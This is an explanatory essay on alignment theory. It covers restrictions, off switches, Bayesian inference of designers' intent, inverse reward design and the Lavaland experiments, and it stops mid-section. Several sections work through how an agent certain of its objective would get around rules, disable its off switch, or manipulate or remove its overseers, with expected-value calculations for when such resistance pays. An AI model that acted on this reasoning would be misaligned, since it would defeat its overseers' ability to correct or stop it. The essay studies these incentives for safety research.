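# Restrictions as Evidence of What an AI's Designers Want

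## Why an agent certain of its objective treats a restriction as an obstacle

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its designers usually also place restrictions on what it may do, such as a rule, a blocked route, a penalty for certain actions or an off switch. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make such agents serve what people want, have long worried that a capable agent would work around its restrictions as it would a wall or a flat battery. A more hopeful line of research starts from the fact that designers have reasons for their restrictions. If they blocked a route, they probably had something in mind, and an agent built to serve them could treat the block as information about what that was.

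Both accounts use the same theory of choice. They differ on whether the agent's objective is already fixed or the agent still has to learn it from people.

### A forbidden shortcut

In expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities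 matter as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes would rank the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery by the main corridor and 11 for one by a quicker shortcut through a ward. The robot is certain that its only objective is to maximize these points. The designers forbid the shortcut and lock the ward door, which makes the shortcut harder to use but still worth one point more than the corridor. Suppose the robot can try to slip in behind a nurse, which loses 0.1 points in delay and works nine times in ten. If this fails, the robot takes the corridor. Its expected score is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 10.8, against 10 for obeying. In general, if the forbidden act adds *g* to the score, and trying to get around the restriction works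 with probability *p* and loses *c* points, the robot gains by trying whenever *pg* is greater than *c*. The designers' reasons for locking the door don't affect this calculation.

The designers can add a penalty. If they catch the robot one time in ten, a penalty of 5 points takes off only 0.5 on average, and the trick still scores higher than obedience; a penalty above 8 points makes obedience the better choice. But the penalty covers only the acts that the designers thought to describe. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, describes what tends to follow. The designers penalise a bad policy, and the agent's best remaining policy looks acceptable. Later the agent gains more options, and its new best policy is very close to the forbidden one, altered just enough to escape the penalty. For example, a system that maximises human happiness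 and is told not to administer heroin is likely to find another chemical with much the same effect.

The article lists three conditions for this pattern. The agent must search for actions by their consequences, so that whatever made the blocked action attractive also makes similar actions attractive. The setting must be too rich for anyone to list all those similar actions. And the agent's objective must leave out something the designers value. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses holds because a designer can check every other square and see that none of them plays the same part, whereas no designer could check every alternative in a hospital.

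An off switch is a restriction that affects nearly everything an agent might do, since an agent that is off can make no further progress on its objective. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in a reference work on alignment, gives the standard illustration, in which a sufficiently capable search for ways to fetch coffee also turns up ways to avoid shutdown, because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Patching the objective tends to replace one problem with another. If the designers reward the existence of a shutdown button, the agent does best when the button exists but nobody presses it. If they reward shutting down whenever people want it to, the agent does best when people do not want it to, so it has a reason to influence them. Arbital recommends building an agent that has no reason to look for a way past the switch, with locks and guards kept as a fallback. It leaves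 the question of how to build such an agent as a major open problem.

### The same restriction as an observation

The hospital's designers may have locked the door because patients sleep in the ward, a fact they overlooked when they wrote the scoring rule. The *true objective* is what the designers want, here quick deliveries and undisturbed patients. The *proxy reward* is what they wrote down, in this case points for speed. One candidate solution comes from *Inverse Reward Design*, in which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that an agent should treat the proxy as evidence about the true objective, not as its definition. On that view, the locked door is also evidence about what the designers want.

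To use an observation, the agent needs probabilities. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities that it gives to the possible true objectives before a piece of evidence comes in, and its *posterior* is the set it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with death rates. About 0.87% of the Americans alive on the first day of 2000 died during that year, so that is the prior for an American picked at random. Then we learn that the person was 75 or older. People of that age made up 57% of those who died but only 6% of the population, so the evidence is about 9.4 times as probable among the dead as in the whole population. Multiplying the prior by 9.4 gives a posterior of 8.2%. In the hospital, H might be "passing through the ward does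 harm" and E "the designers locked the door". The lock raises the probability of harm if designers lock doors more often where passage does harm, but leaves it unchanged if they lock doors at random.

A robot that is certain of its objective can still infer that the lock protects sleeping patients, and use that conclusion to predict when the nurses will be watching the door. The inference improves its forecasts of people but does not change how it scores outcomes. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on human power to override AI systems, distinguishes between an agent representing where its objective came from and being uncertain about that objective when it decides what to do. An agent can do the first without the second, so more intelligence does not by itself make it treat a restriction as evidence about what it should pursue. For that, its objective has to be "whatever the designers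 want", with the details still open.

### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Designers need to do more than make the agent unsure. Suppose that, after considering the lock and everything else it knows, the robot gives probability 0.8 to a reward function on which only speed matters and 0.2 to one on which the patients matter as well. In the scores below, the main corridor counts as zero.

| | Only speed matters (0.8) | Patients matter too (0.2) | Average |
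|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through the ward | +1 | −2 | +0.4 |
| Main corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average for the shortcut is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so the robot takes it. A second robot, certain that the shortcut is worth 0.4, does the same, and each would accept a loss of up to 0.4 to get past the lock. If the harm to patients counts as −5 instead of −2, the average falls to −0.2 and the uncertain robot keeps out of the ward. A robot certain that the shortcut is worth −0.2 also keeps out, so the choice of route never shows which robot is uncertain.

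Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result. Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves step by step between states and collects reward in each. Fix a policy π, meaning a rule for what to do in every state. The total reward that the policy can expect is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states, in which each weight reflects how often and how soon the policy visits that state. Write the weights as *w*(π) and the rewards as a vector *R*. The value of the policy is then *w*(π) · *R*, and its average over an uncertain *R* is

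E[*w*(π) · *R*] = *w*(π) · E[*R*].

This holds for every policy, so the policy that does best on average over the candidate reward functions is the best policy for the average reward function.

The proof assumes that the weights *w* stay the same whichever reward function is the true one. If the robot could learn something about the true objective on its way and change course, the places it visited would depend on *R*, and *w* could no longer be factored out of the average. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) singles out this step, noting that an agent can ignore uncertainty about its reward only if it can learn nothing more about that reward, and that it could learn more from a human who can switch it off.

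*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the value of reward information as the difference between the expected reward of an agent that learns the true reward function before choosing a policy and that of an agent that must optimise the average. In the table, a robot that learns the true function first takes the shortcut in the 80% of cases where only speed matters, and otherwise keeps to the corridor. Its expected reward is 0.8, against 0.4 for the robot that cannot learn, so the information is worth 0.4. This value is never negative, because a policy chosen with the reward function known does at least as well under that function as any policy chosen in advance. It can easily be zero, though. If the shortcut were better under both reward functions, learning which one was true would not change the robot's choice.

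The reduction to an average applies to agents that maximise expected reward. A cautious planner, which gives extra weight to the bad cases, can behave differently under uncertainty even with nothing left to learn, and *Inverse Reward Design* pairs its inference with this kind of planning. The paper also calls uncertainty about the true reward "only half the battle", since an agent may be unsure about the wrong things. An agent that maximises expected reward and has learned all it ever expects to learn goes back to acting on the average, which is the root of the objection that alignment researchers call fully updated deference.

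### Waiting for lightning

Even an agent that is unsure of its objective gains nothing from human intervention if it treats the human's decision as a random event. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show this with a small model in which a robot has three moves. It can carry out its plan at once, which is worth *U* to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch the robot off.

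Suppose the robot treats the human's choice as a draw from a fixed distribution that has no connection with *U*. With probability *p* the human lets the plan go ahead. Waiting is then worth

*pU* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pU*,

while the better of the other two moves is worth max{*U*, 0}. If *U* is positive, waiting throws away some of it: with *U* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.9 the robot gets 0.36 by waiting and 0.4 by acting. If *U* is negative, waiting risks doing harm that switching off would have avoided. The best that waiting can manage is a tie, for instance when *U* is zero or when the human is sure to allow a good plan. An uncertain robot is in the same position, with the average of *U* in place of *U*.

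Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an interruption to a lightning strike. Lightning is as likely to hit the robot on its way to do good as on its way to do harm, so P(E | H) equals P(E) and, by Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior. A robot that expects lightning has reason to fit a lightning rod. A robot that treats its designers' interruptions as equally uninformative will likewise disable the switch whenever its plan looks good and disabling it takes little enough effort.

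The opposite case is a robot that models the human as choosing for reasons but is itself certain of *U*. If the plan is worth +1 and the human wrongly blocks it one time in ten, waiting yields 0.9 on average and acting yields 1. The two are equal only if the human never makes a mistake, and then the robot is indifferent between them. Waiting is better only when the robot is uncertain about the objective and the human's choices track that objective, which is the case the off-switch theorem covers.

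However, a robot can be certain of its objective and still be uncertain about other things. As the same paper notes, a human may know a fact that the robot lacks. A robot might know exactly how much undisturbed sleep is worth but not know that there are patients in the ward tonight. The locked door is then useful evidence to the robot, even though it fully knows its objective.

### Override as a cost for almost any goal

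Clark develops this last point in a paper dated August 2026, which is probably the most careful recent statement of the pessimistic account. It concerns agents that hold their objective as "settled", meaning that they see no corrective value in human intervention. A settled agent does not expect an override to teach it about its goal or to catch its mistakes. An agent that is sure of its goal but expects its overseers to catch its mistakes is not settled, and may do better by keeping those overseers.

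For a settled agent, let *X* be what it expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, *v* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the loss it expects when that happens. Its expected achievement is *X* − *vL*. With *X* = 100, *v* = 0.05 and *L* = 80, oversight lowers its expected achievement by 4 points. This applies to almost any goal that takes time and requires the agent to keep running with its objective unchanged, since a shutdown or a rewritten objective would interfere with it. Clark concedes that the claim is "nearly analytic" once all its conditions are met. The substantive question is how often real agents meet them.

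A loss of 4 points gives the agent an incentive to resist, but doesn't by itself predict that it will rebel. Clark compares four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing them. Every response except compliance brings its own losses and risks provoking the intervention it was meant to prevent. Suppose a campaign of influence loses the agent 0.5 points, has an even chance of recovering 2 of the 4 points, and has a one-in-ten chance of provoking a crackdown in which the agent loses 90 points instead of 4. Relative to compliance, the campaign is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.1 × (90 − 4) = −8.1, so the agent does better to comply. If the chance of a crackdown were one in five hundred, the campaign would be worth about +0.3. Whether an agent certain of its objective obeys thus depends on how well its overseers can detect what it is doing, and Clark notes that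 influence over the overseers can itself weaken detection.

A benevolent goal offers only limited protection. An agent whose goal is human welfare would defeat its own purpose by destroying humanity, but few people have the power to override it. Clark estimates around 20,000 in a population of 8.1 billion. If the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, and manipulation harms only the people manipulated, then gaining control of these overseers through manipulation barely reduces the total. Clark acknowledges that this result fails on theories of welfare that count it as a loss to everybody when humans lose the power to govern the machine.

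Clark also exempts agents that have well-founded uncertainty about their objective and correctly model humans as its source. For these agents the argument can reverse, making humans' ability to intervene worth preserving. Clark calls this exemption the strongest available reply to the paper, but conjectures that it will seldom apply by default, because present training methods optimise behaviour against fixed proxy rewards and do not specify an objective for the agent to be uncertain about. Training on human feedback weakens this reason, because it consists largely of people catching a system's errors. That experience might lead an agent to expect correction to be useful, and an agent with that expectation is no longer settled by Clark's definition.

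## When a restriction gives breaking it negative expected value

Suppose the designers have left the hospital robot a written rule against deliveries through the ward. The robot reads it at night, when it can't ask anyone what the rule is for. The designers didn't know about tonight's delivery when they wrote the rule, so it is a cruder guide to what they want than a veto from a human who has seen the robot's plan. The rule can still be enough to keep the robot out of the ward, provided the robot is unsure what the designers want.

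### The condition

As before, the main corridor counts as zero. Let the shortcut gain *G* if it is harmless and lose *L* if it is harmful, and let *q* be the robot's probability of harm after it has read the rule. Breaking the rule is then worth

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*,

which is negative when *q*/(1 − *q*) is greater than *G*/*L*. The fraction *q*/(1 − *q*) is the *odds* of harm: a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is simple in this form. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With a prior probability of harm *p*, the robot therefore expects to lose by breaking the rule when

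*p*/(1 − *p*) × P(forbid | harmful)/P(forbid | harmless) > *G*/*L*.

Breaking a restriction has negative expected value if the designers forbid harmful shortcuts often enough compared with harmless ones. The robot doesn't have to know the designers' reasons or think the designers are especially wise.

Suppose the shortcut is worth +1 if harmless, with probability 0.9, and −5 if harmful, with probability 0.1. Before the robot sees any rule, the shortcut's expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and the robot would take it. Suppose also that designers forbid harmful shortcuts 80% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time. A rule against the shortcut is then 8 times as likely if the shortcut is harmful, so seeing one raises the odds of harm from 1/9 to 8/9, a probability of about 47%. The expected value of breaking the rule is 0.53 × 1 − 0.47 × 5, or about −1.8, so the robot takes the corridor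 even though it still thinks the shortcut is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

| Situation | Prior chance of harm | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm after the rule | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective designers | 10% | 8 | 47% | −1.8 |
| Designers who forbid both kinds equally often | 10% | 1 | 10% | +0.4 |
| Break-even | 10% | 1.8 | 17% | 0 |
| Selective designers, low prior | 1% | 8 | 7.5% | +0.55 |

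The break-even ratio of 1.8 is low. If designers forbid 80% of harmful shortcuts, they could also forbid up to 44% of harmless ones and the robot would still do better to obey.

The prior matters just as much. In the last row the rule multiplies the odds by 8, as in the first, but the robot was so confident beforehand that the posterior is only 7.5%. This rule keeps the robot out of the ward only if its prior is at least 2.4%, and no rule can if its prior is zero. A robot that becomes steadily surer of what its designers want gets closer to the case in the last row, and the objection about fully updated deference starts from that case.

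With the original 10% prior, the robot also benefits from having rules. If it ignores them, it earns 0.4 on average. If it takes the shortcut only when no rule forbids it, it earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 from harmless shortcuts and loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1 on harmful ones that the designers missed, for an average of 0.71. Removing the rules would therefore lower the robot's average by 0.31, which is the value of the information they provide.

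### Rules among other human choices

The figures of 80% and 10% need a model of the people who write rules. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply a general one. They treat a piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the robot often has to work out for itself because nobody lists them. A notice has no reward of its own, so the model also needs a *grounding*, a function that maps each option to what the robot would do as a result. The person then picks option *c* with probability

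P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c*′))),

where *r* is the true reward function, ψ is the grounding, the sum runs over all the options *c*′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, mistakes become rare, and expensive mistakes become rare soonest.

In the hospital, the designers can forbid the shortcut, in which case the robot takes the corridor for 0, or write nothing, in which case it takes the shortcut for +1 if that is harmless and −5 if it is harmful. With β at about 1.95, designers who have thought of the shortcut forbid a harmless one one time in eight and a harmful one almost always. If they think of it four times in five, they forbid a harmless shortcut 10% of the time and a harmful one 80% of the time, the same as in the example.

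Many other human acts fit the same formula. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so the robot should infer that stopping was probably better than whatever it was about to do. When someone pushes a robot arm aside, the alternatives are all the other pushes they could have given it. Jeon and colleagues also treat the written objective as a choice among the reward functions the designers could have written, which is the idea behind inverse reward design.

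The meaning of a spoken prohibition depends partly on what else the person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so, and Jeon and colleagues conclude that doing nothing would be a mistake. The delivery robot should likewise keep making deliveries by another route. The kind of intervention can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues suggest that if a person switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, switching it off was probably the more fitting response.

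In this model, the likelihood ratios of two human choices multiply if the choices are independent once the true reward is fixed. Suppose a nurse who doesn't know about the designers' rule puts a note on the ward door asking robots to keep out, and is as selective as the designers. The combined ratio is 64. Even a robot with a 1% prior for harm now puts the chance of harm at 39%, and breaking the rule has an expected value of about −1.4. If the nurse had just copied the designers' rule, the note would add no evidence.

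All this depends on the robot knowing what options the designers had and having an accurate model of people. Jeon and colleagues warn that leaving the set of options implicit is risky because the robot may guess it wrong, and that a robot with a mistaken model of the human may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. If the designers could only close the whole east wing to robots with a single switch, a robot that thinks they could have closed each door separately will treat the closure as much stronger evidence about the ward than it is.

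### Rules that are weak evidence

Over-broad rules are the most common case. A designer who bans every unusual route as a precaution will forbid most harmful routes and many harmless ones. If the designers forbid harmless shortcuts half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the ratio falls to 1.6 and breaking the rule has an expected value of about +0.09. Extra bans on harmless acts make every ban weaker evidence, so a long list of blanket prohibitions may restrain this kind of agent less than a short list of carefully chosen ones.

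Yet rule-makers have good reason to write broadly. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat a rule as a low-effort approximation of the agreement that the people affected would reach if they could bargain over each case. A rule precise enough to settle every case would no longer be simple, and rules are useful mainly because they are simple. Their example is a road sign reading "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car carrying medical staff might reasonably drive past it, while an ambulance whose driver is on a social visit should not. Similarly, a town that bans noise after ten at night might allow an exception for a New Year's Eve party if every neighbour has agreed to it.

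Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could tell such cases apart. They wrote 240 situations that an AI agent might meet, such as deciding whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the research collaborator who owns it can't be reached. In half of them, following the familiar rule gave the same answer as working out what the affected people would agree to. In the other half, everyone involved would gain if the agent broke the rule. When prompted to find the relevant rule and apply it, the models did well on the first half and badly on the second. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both, but their answers were much longer.

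But the researchers supplied the correct answers, and in the hard cases the correct answer was to break the rule. The result shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning when told to, but not how often they would imagine consent when the collaborator would have refused. In terms of the condition above, an agent that assumes consent too easily has set its prior for harm too low.

A rule can also remain in place after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the designers closed the ward route because of patients who may since have gone home, in which case using the route would be harmless. Breaking the rule has positive expected value once the chance of harm drops below one in six. Starting from a 47% chance of harm, the robot would have to be about 65% sure that the patients had gone home to reach that threshold.

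The robot could look for better evidence in how people treat the rule. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people infer unwritten rules. They asked 200 Americans about two scenes, one of a diner leaving a tray on the table and one of a pedestrian dropping paper in the street. After seeing the breach, participants thought a rule against it was less likely to exist. They raised their estimate if a bystander then asked the offender to put things right. In Tan and Ong's models, everyone in a place shares the same norms but each person has their own desires, so several people's behaviour can be evidence about the same norm. In the littering scene, the predictions of their fullest model correlated with participants' judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.77 for a model with only desires and 0.46 for one with only norms.

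By the same reasoning, if a robot sees porters wheel trolleys through the ward every night and the nurses don't complain, it has reason to think the rule has lapsed, though less reason if the rule only ever applied to robots.

Some restrictions are accidental. Unlike a written rule, a door can lock without anyone deciding to lock it. Suppose the ward door locks automatically one night in five, for reasons that have nothing to do with patients, and otherwise locks only when the designers decide on it. It is then locked in 84% of harmful cases and 28% of harmless ones. The ratio between these drops from 8 to 3, so the chance of harm when the door is locked is 25% and the shortcut's expected value is −0.5. If accidental locking happens on more than about 44% of nights, the shortcut is worth taking again.

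A rule is harder to judge when its designers may have had another case in mind, because a large gain is a good reason to break the rule only if they did not foresee it. Suppose a patient on the far side of the building urgently needs a drug, so that the shortcut is worth +5 if harmless instead of +1. If the designers never considered urgent deliveries, the ratio is still 8, and breaking the rule is worth (9 × 5 − 8 × 5)/17, or about +0.3. But under the choice model, with β at 1.95, designers who had considered urgent deliveries would forbid a harmless shortcut only about once in 17,000 times. The rule would then be overwhelming evidence of harm, and breaking it would be worth close to −5.

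In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) study how a listener might infer how widely an utterance is meant to apply, as well as what it means. In their mushroom-picking setting, a guide can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that spots are good. An instruction helps most in the patch the listener is looking at, while a description helps more in later patches that the guide hasn't seen. The *horizon* is the number of patches the guide is planning for. The proposed listener infers the horizon and the reward function together, using the kind of utterance as one clue.

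Ninety-nine participants playing the guide produced 2,772 utterances. They preferred instructions when a tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more to come. The researchers then measured the average reward different listeners would earn in new patches. A listener that took every utterance literally earned 0.79. Two that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the horizon earned 0.94, marginally more than a listener given the true horizon. This was a toy setting with nine mushrooms, but the lesson also applies to the hospital. A bare "no deliveries through the ward" is closer to an instruction, so the robot should be careful about extending it to other wards or to an emergency. "Patients in the ward wake easily" would give the robot a reason it could apply in both cases.

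### Whether silence is permission

Most actions an agent could take are neither explicitly permitted nor explicitly forbidden. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, has two opposite principles for such cases. The natural liberty principle permits whatever no rule forbids, while the residual prohibition principle forbids whatever no rule permits.

People infer that an act the rules don't mention is allowed or forbidden depending on which rules they have seen. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told adults about a farm where the mice have a book containing only two rules, then asked about a barn that neither rule mentions. Participants rated a visit to that barn 5.74 out of 6 for permissibility when the rules forbade two other barns, and 1.93 when the rules allowed two other barns. This replicates earlier work by Nichols and Gaus,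 who explain it by assuming that whoever teaches the rules knows them all and states the most informative ones. If most barns are open, the teacher names the closed ones because that is quicker.

The results were less definite for rules about what the mice *must* do. The average rating was 4.02, and young children tended to draw the opposite conclusion from adults. A task given to an agent is usually this kind of rule, since it states what to do and leaves the rest open.

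The farm's rule book is short and complete, and the teacher knows all four barns. Designers are rarely in that position, so how strongly a missing rule suggests that an act is harmless depends on how likely they were to have thought of the act. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of being harmful, and designers who think of it forbid it almost always if it is harmful and one time in eight if it isn't. If they had an 80% chance of thinking of it and there is no rule, the probability of harm falls to 2.4%, and the shortcut's expected value is about +0.86. If they had only a 5% chance, the probability of harm falls only to 9.6%. A ban multiplies the odds of harm by 8 in both cases, because designers can only forbid what they have thought of.

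When the designers have left something out, an agent may find other evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place reflects their preferences. In the paper's main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. She has been walking around the room for some time and could easily have knocked the vase over. Because it is still intact, the robot can infer that she took care to avoid it.

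The paper's algorithm works out how probable the present state would be if Alice had been acting on each candidate reward function, adding up all the ways she could have brought it about. It then favours the reward functions that make the state most probable. In small grid worlds, a robot using it steered round the vase, and also worked out that it should harvest apples after seeing a basket of apples. The method only works for things Alice has had some influence on. The paper notes that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so the method would never detect this preference.

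One of their tests is relevant to cases where designers gave no rule. They moved the vase to a spot that Alice would never have passed on the way to her goal but that lay on the robot's route. The intact vase was no longer evidence that she cared about it, because it would have survived either way. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight of nearly zero, and the robot walked through the vase. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the algorithm had to account for paths on which she might have broken the vase, and the robot went around it. The robot did better with less certainty about which situations Alice had faced. A missing rule is likewise no evidence of what designers want if the question never came up for them.

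The cautious alternative is to assume residual prohibition. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh argue that a safe agent should change only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and they give it a strategy for asking about the others. If it has no one to ask, the agent has to leave those other features alone, which can have bad results. Shah and colleagues included a test in which a toy train needed a fresh battery, although the robot's instructions mentioned only reaching a door. Two methods that penalise changes to the surroundings let the train stop, while the robot that inferred Alice's preferences from the room delivered the battery.

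Loopholes appear when an agent relies too heavily on natural liberty. Suppose the ward has a laundry hatch as well as a door, and the rule mentions only the door. An agent with a fixed score will use the hatch, which is another case of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. For an agent that treats the rule as evidence, the hatch's resemblance to the door is a reason to think the hatch may be harmful too. Suppose the hatch does harm in 90% of the cases where the door would, and in no others. After reading the rule about the door, the robot should put the chance that the hatch is harmful at 42%, which gives using it an expected value of about −1.5.

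That calculation doesn't account for the designers not mentioning the hatch. If the robot were certain that they had considered the hatch and chosen not to mention it, it could go through with almost no fear of harm. Before taking their silence into account, the robot would need to be at least 75% sure that they had thought of the hatch for using it to be worthwhile. A rule that lists every entrance to the ward except the hatch might justify that much confidence, but a notice on the door wouldn't.

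The robot can make this inference only if it has some idea of what the rule is for. Much current work on learning restrictions doesn't aim to discover that purpose. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method for inferring constraints from the movements of an expert who respects them, without examples of violations, and tests it on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) assume that the learner can see the rewards of a task but not its constraints or the costs of breaking them. Their algorithm scores each possible step by combining its expected reward with its estimated safety, to avoid too much caution or too much risk. Both methods learn where an expert doesn't go. In the hospital, that would keep a robot away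 from the door, but whether it also avoided the hatch would depend on how similar the two looked in the data.

Even an agent that reasons about purposes can find a loophole if it searches hard enough. Suppose it considers fifty ways around a rule and has an independent 2% chance each time of badly underestimating the harm. The chance that it misjudges at least one is about 64%. A plan looks better than it is when the agent has underestimated its harm, so an agent looking for the highest expected value will tend to choose a plan it has misjudged.

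## Inverse reward design: treating a written objective as evidence

Designers can leave a case out of a scoring rule just as they can leave a laundry hatch out of a prohibition. If the hospital's designers tested their robot only in corridors, the points they chose for speed show how they want it to behave in corridors, but may show very little about wards. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build a method on this observation. They treat the whole proxy reward, including any penalties, as a choice the designer made with a particular setting in mind, and infer from it what the designer probably wanted.

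### From the objective to the proxy and back

In their example, an engineer named Alice has a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass. Alice wants it to arrive quickly and keep off the grass. She can't write down everything she wants, so she looks for a proxy objective that makes the robot behave well on a training map. The robot then has the inverse problem of inferring Alice's true objective from the proxy and the map.

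The method represents an objective as a list of weights. Each path ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and the reward for the path is the weighted sum *w* · φ(ξ). Let *w* be Alice's true weights and *v* the proxy weights she writes down. Let *f*(*v*) be the average features of the paths that the robot would take on the training map if it followed *v*. The proxy then earns Alice *w* · *f*(*v*) on that map, and the model assumes that she chooses it with probability

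P(*v* | *w*) = exp(β × *w* · *f*(*v*)) / Z(*w*),

where Z(*w*) is the sum of exp(β × *w* · *f*(*v*′)) over all the proxies *v*′ that she could have written. This is the same choice model as for written rules, and a higher β here means a more competent designer. The robot inverts the formula with Bayes' rule:

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × *w* · *f*(*v*)) / Z(*w*).

Suppose the training map offers a dirt route and a shorter route across grass, and Alice can write either a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass. If she cares about the grass, the dirt route is worth 1 to her and the grass route 0. If she doesn't, the values are reversed. With β = 2, she writes the dirt proxy 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. A robot that finds the dirt proxy should therefore multiply the odds that she cares about the grass by 7.4.

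The *normalising constant* Z(*w*) has only two terms here. In general Alice could write any weights, so the sum runs over infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out where it would lead. The robot can't leave Z out, because Z differs between candidate objectives. Take a third objective, on which the dirt route is worth 100 and the grass route 101. If Alice held this objective, she would probably have written the grass proxy. Yet without Z, it would score e²⁰⁰ for the dirt proxy, against e² for the objective that penalises grass. Dividing by Z corrects this, because the third objective's Z also includes the grass proxy's term, which is larger than e²⁰⁰.

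Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, the robot draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans a path for each, and adds up their terms. This worked better when the sum also included the candidate objective itself, to represent the case where Alice writes down exactly what she wants.

The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the paths the robot could take on the training map:

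Z(*w*) ≈ (Σ exp(*w* · φ(ξ)))^β.

This constant comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring an objective from demonstrations. In effect, the robot computes how it would behave on the training map under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and looks for objectives that would explain the demonstrations. The more competent the robot assumes Alice is, the larger β is.

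### A map without lava

Suppose Alice's training map has no lava, but the robot later encounters some. No path on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in *w* · *f*(*v*) and in every term of Z. The probability that Alice would write her proxy is the same whether lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 to her. The posterior on the lava weight therefore equals the prior, as long as the prior doesn't link lava to the terrains that were on the map. Her proxy may give lava a weight of zero, but that isn't evidence of what lava is worth to her. A higher β makes no difference, since even a perfect designer has no reason to penalise lava on a map without any.

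The same proxy would support a very different conclusion if the training map had lava on it. Suppose a shortcut over one lava cell saves 2 points, and Alice writes a proxy with no lava penalty, which sends the robot across. If touching lava is worth −10 to her, crossing is worth −8 overall, and with β = 2 she would choose this proxy over one that avoids the lava only about once in nine million times. If lava is harmless, she would choose it 98% of the time. The missing penalty is now overwhelming evidence that lava is safe. So the robot needs an accurate record of what the designer was looking at. If Alice overlooked harmful lava that was on the map, the robot will be confident that lava is safe.

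Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to *pragmatics*, the part of linguistics that studies how people use context to work out what a speaker means. In their example, which follows the philosopher Paul Grice, someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Recent models of this inference start with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. The speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and the real listener infers the speaker's meaning from them. In inverse reward design, the literal listener is a robot that maximises the proxy as written, Alice is the speaker, and the robot that infers her objective is the real listener.

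The comparison also explains why a missing lava penalty is informative on some maps but not others. "Some" implies "not all" only because "all" would have told the listener more. Similarly, the missing penalty is informative only if including it would have changed the robot's behaviour, as it would on a map with lava in the way but not on a map without lava.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design, one for each approximation of Z. For each robot, they measured the share of runs in which it touched lava.

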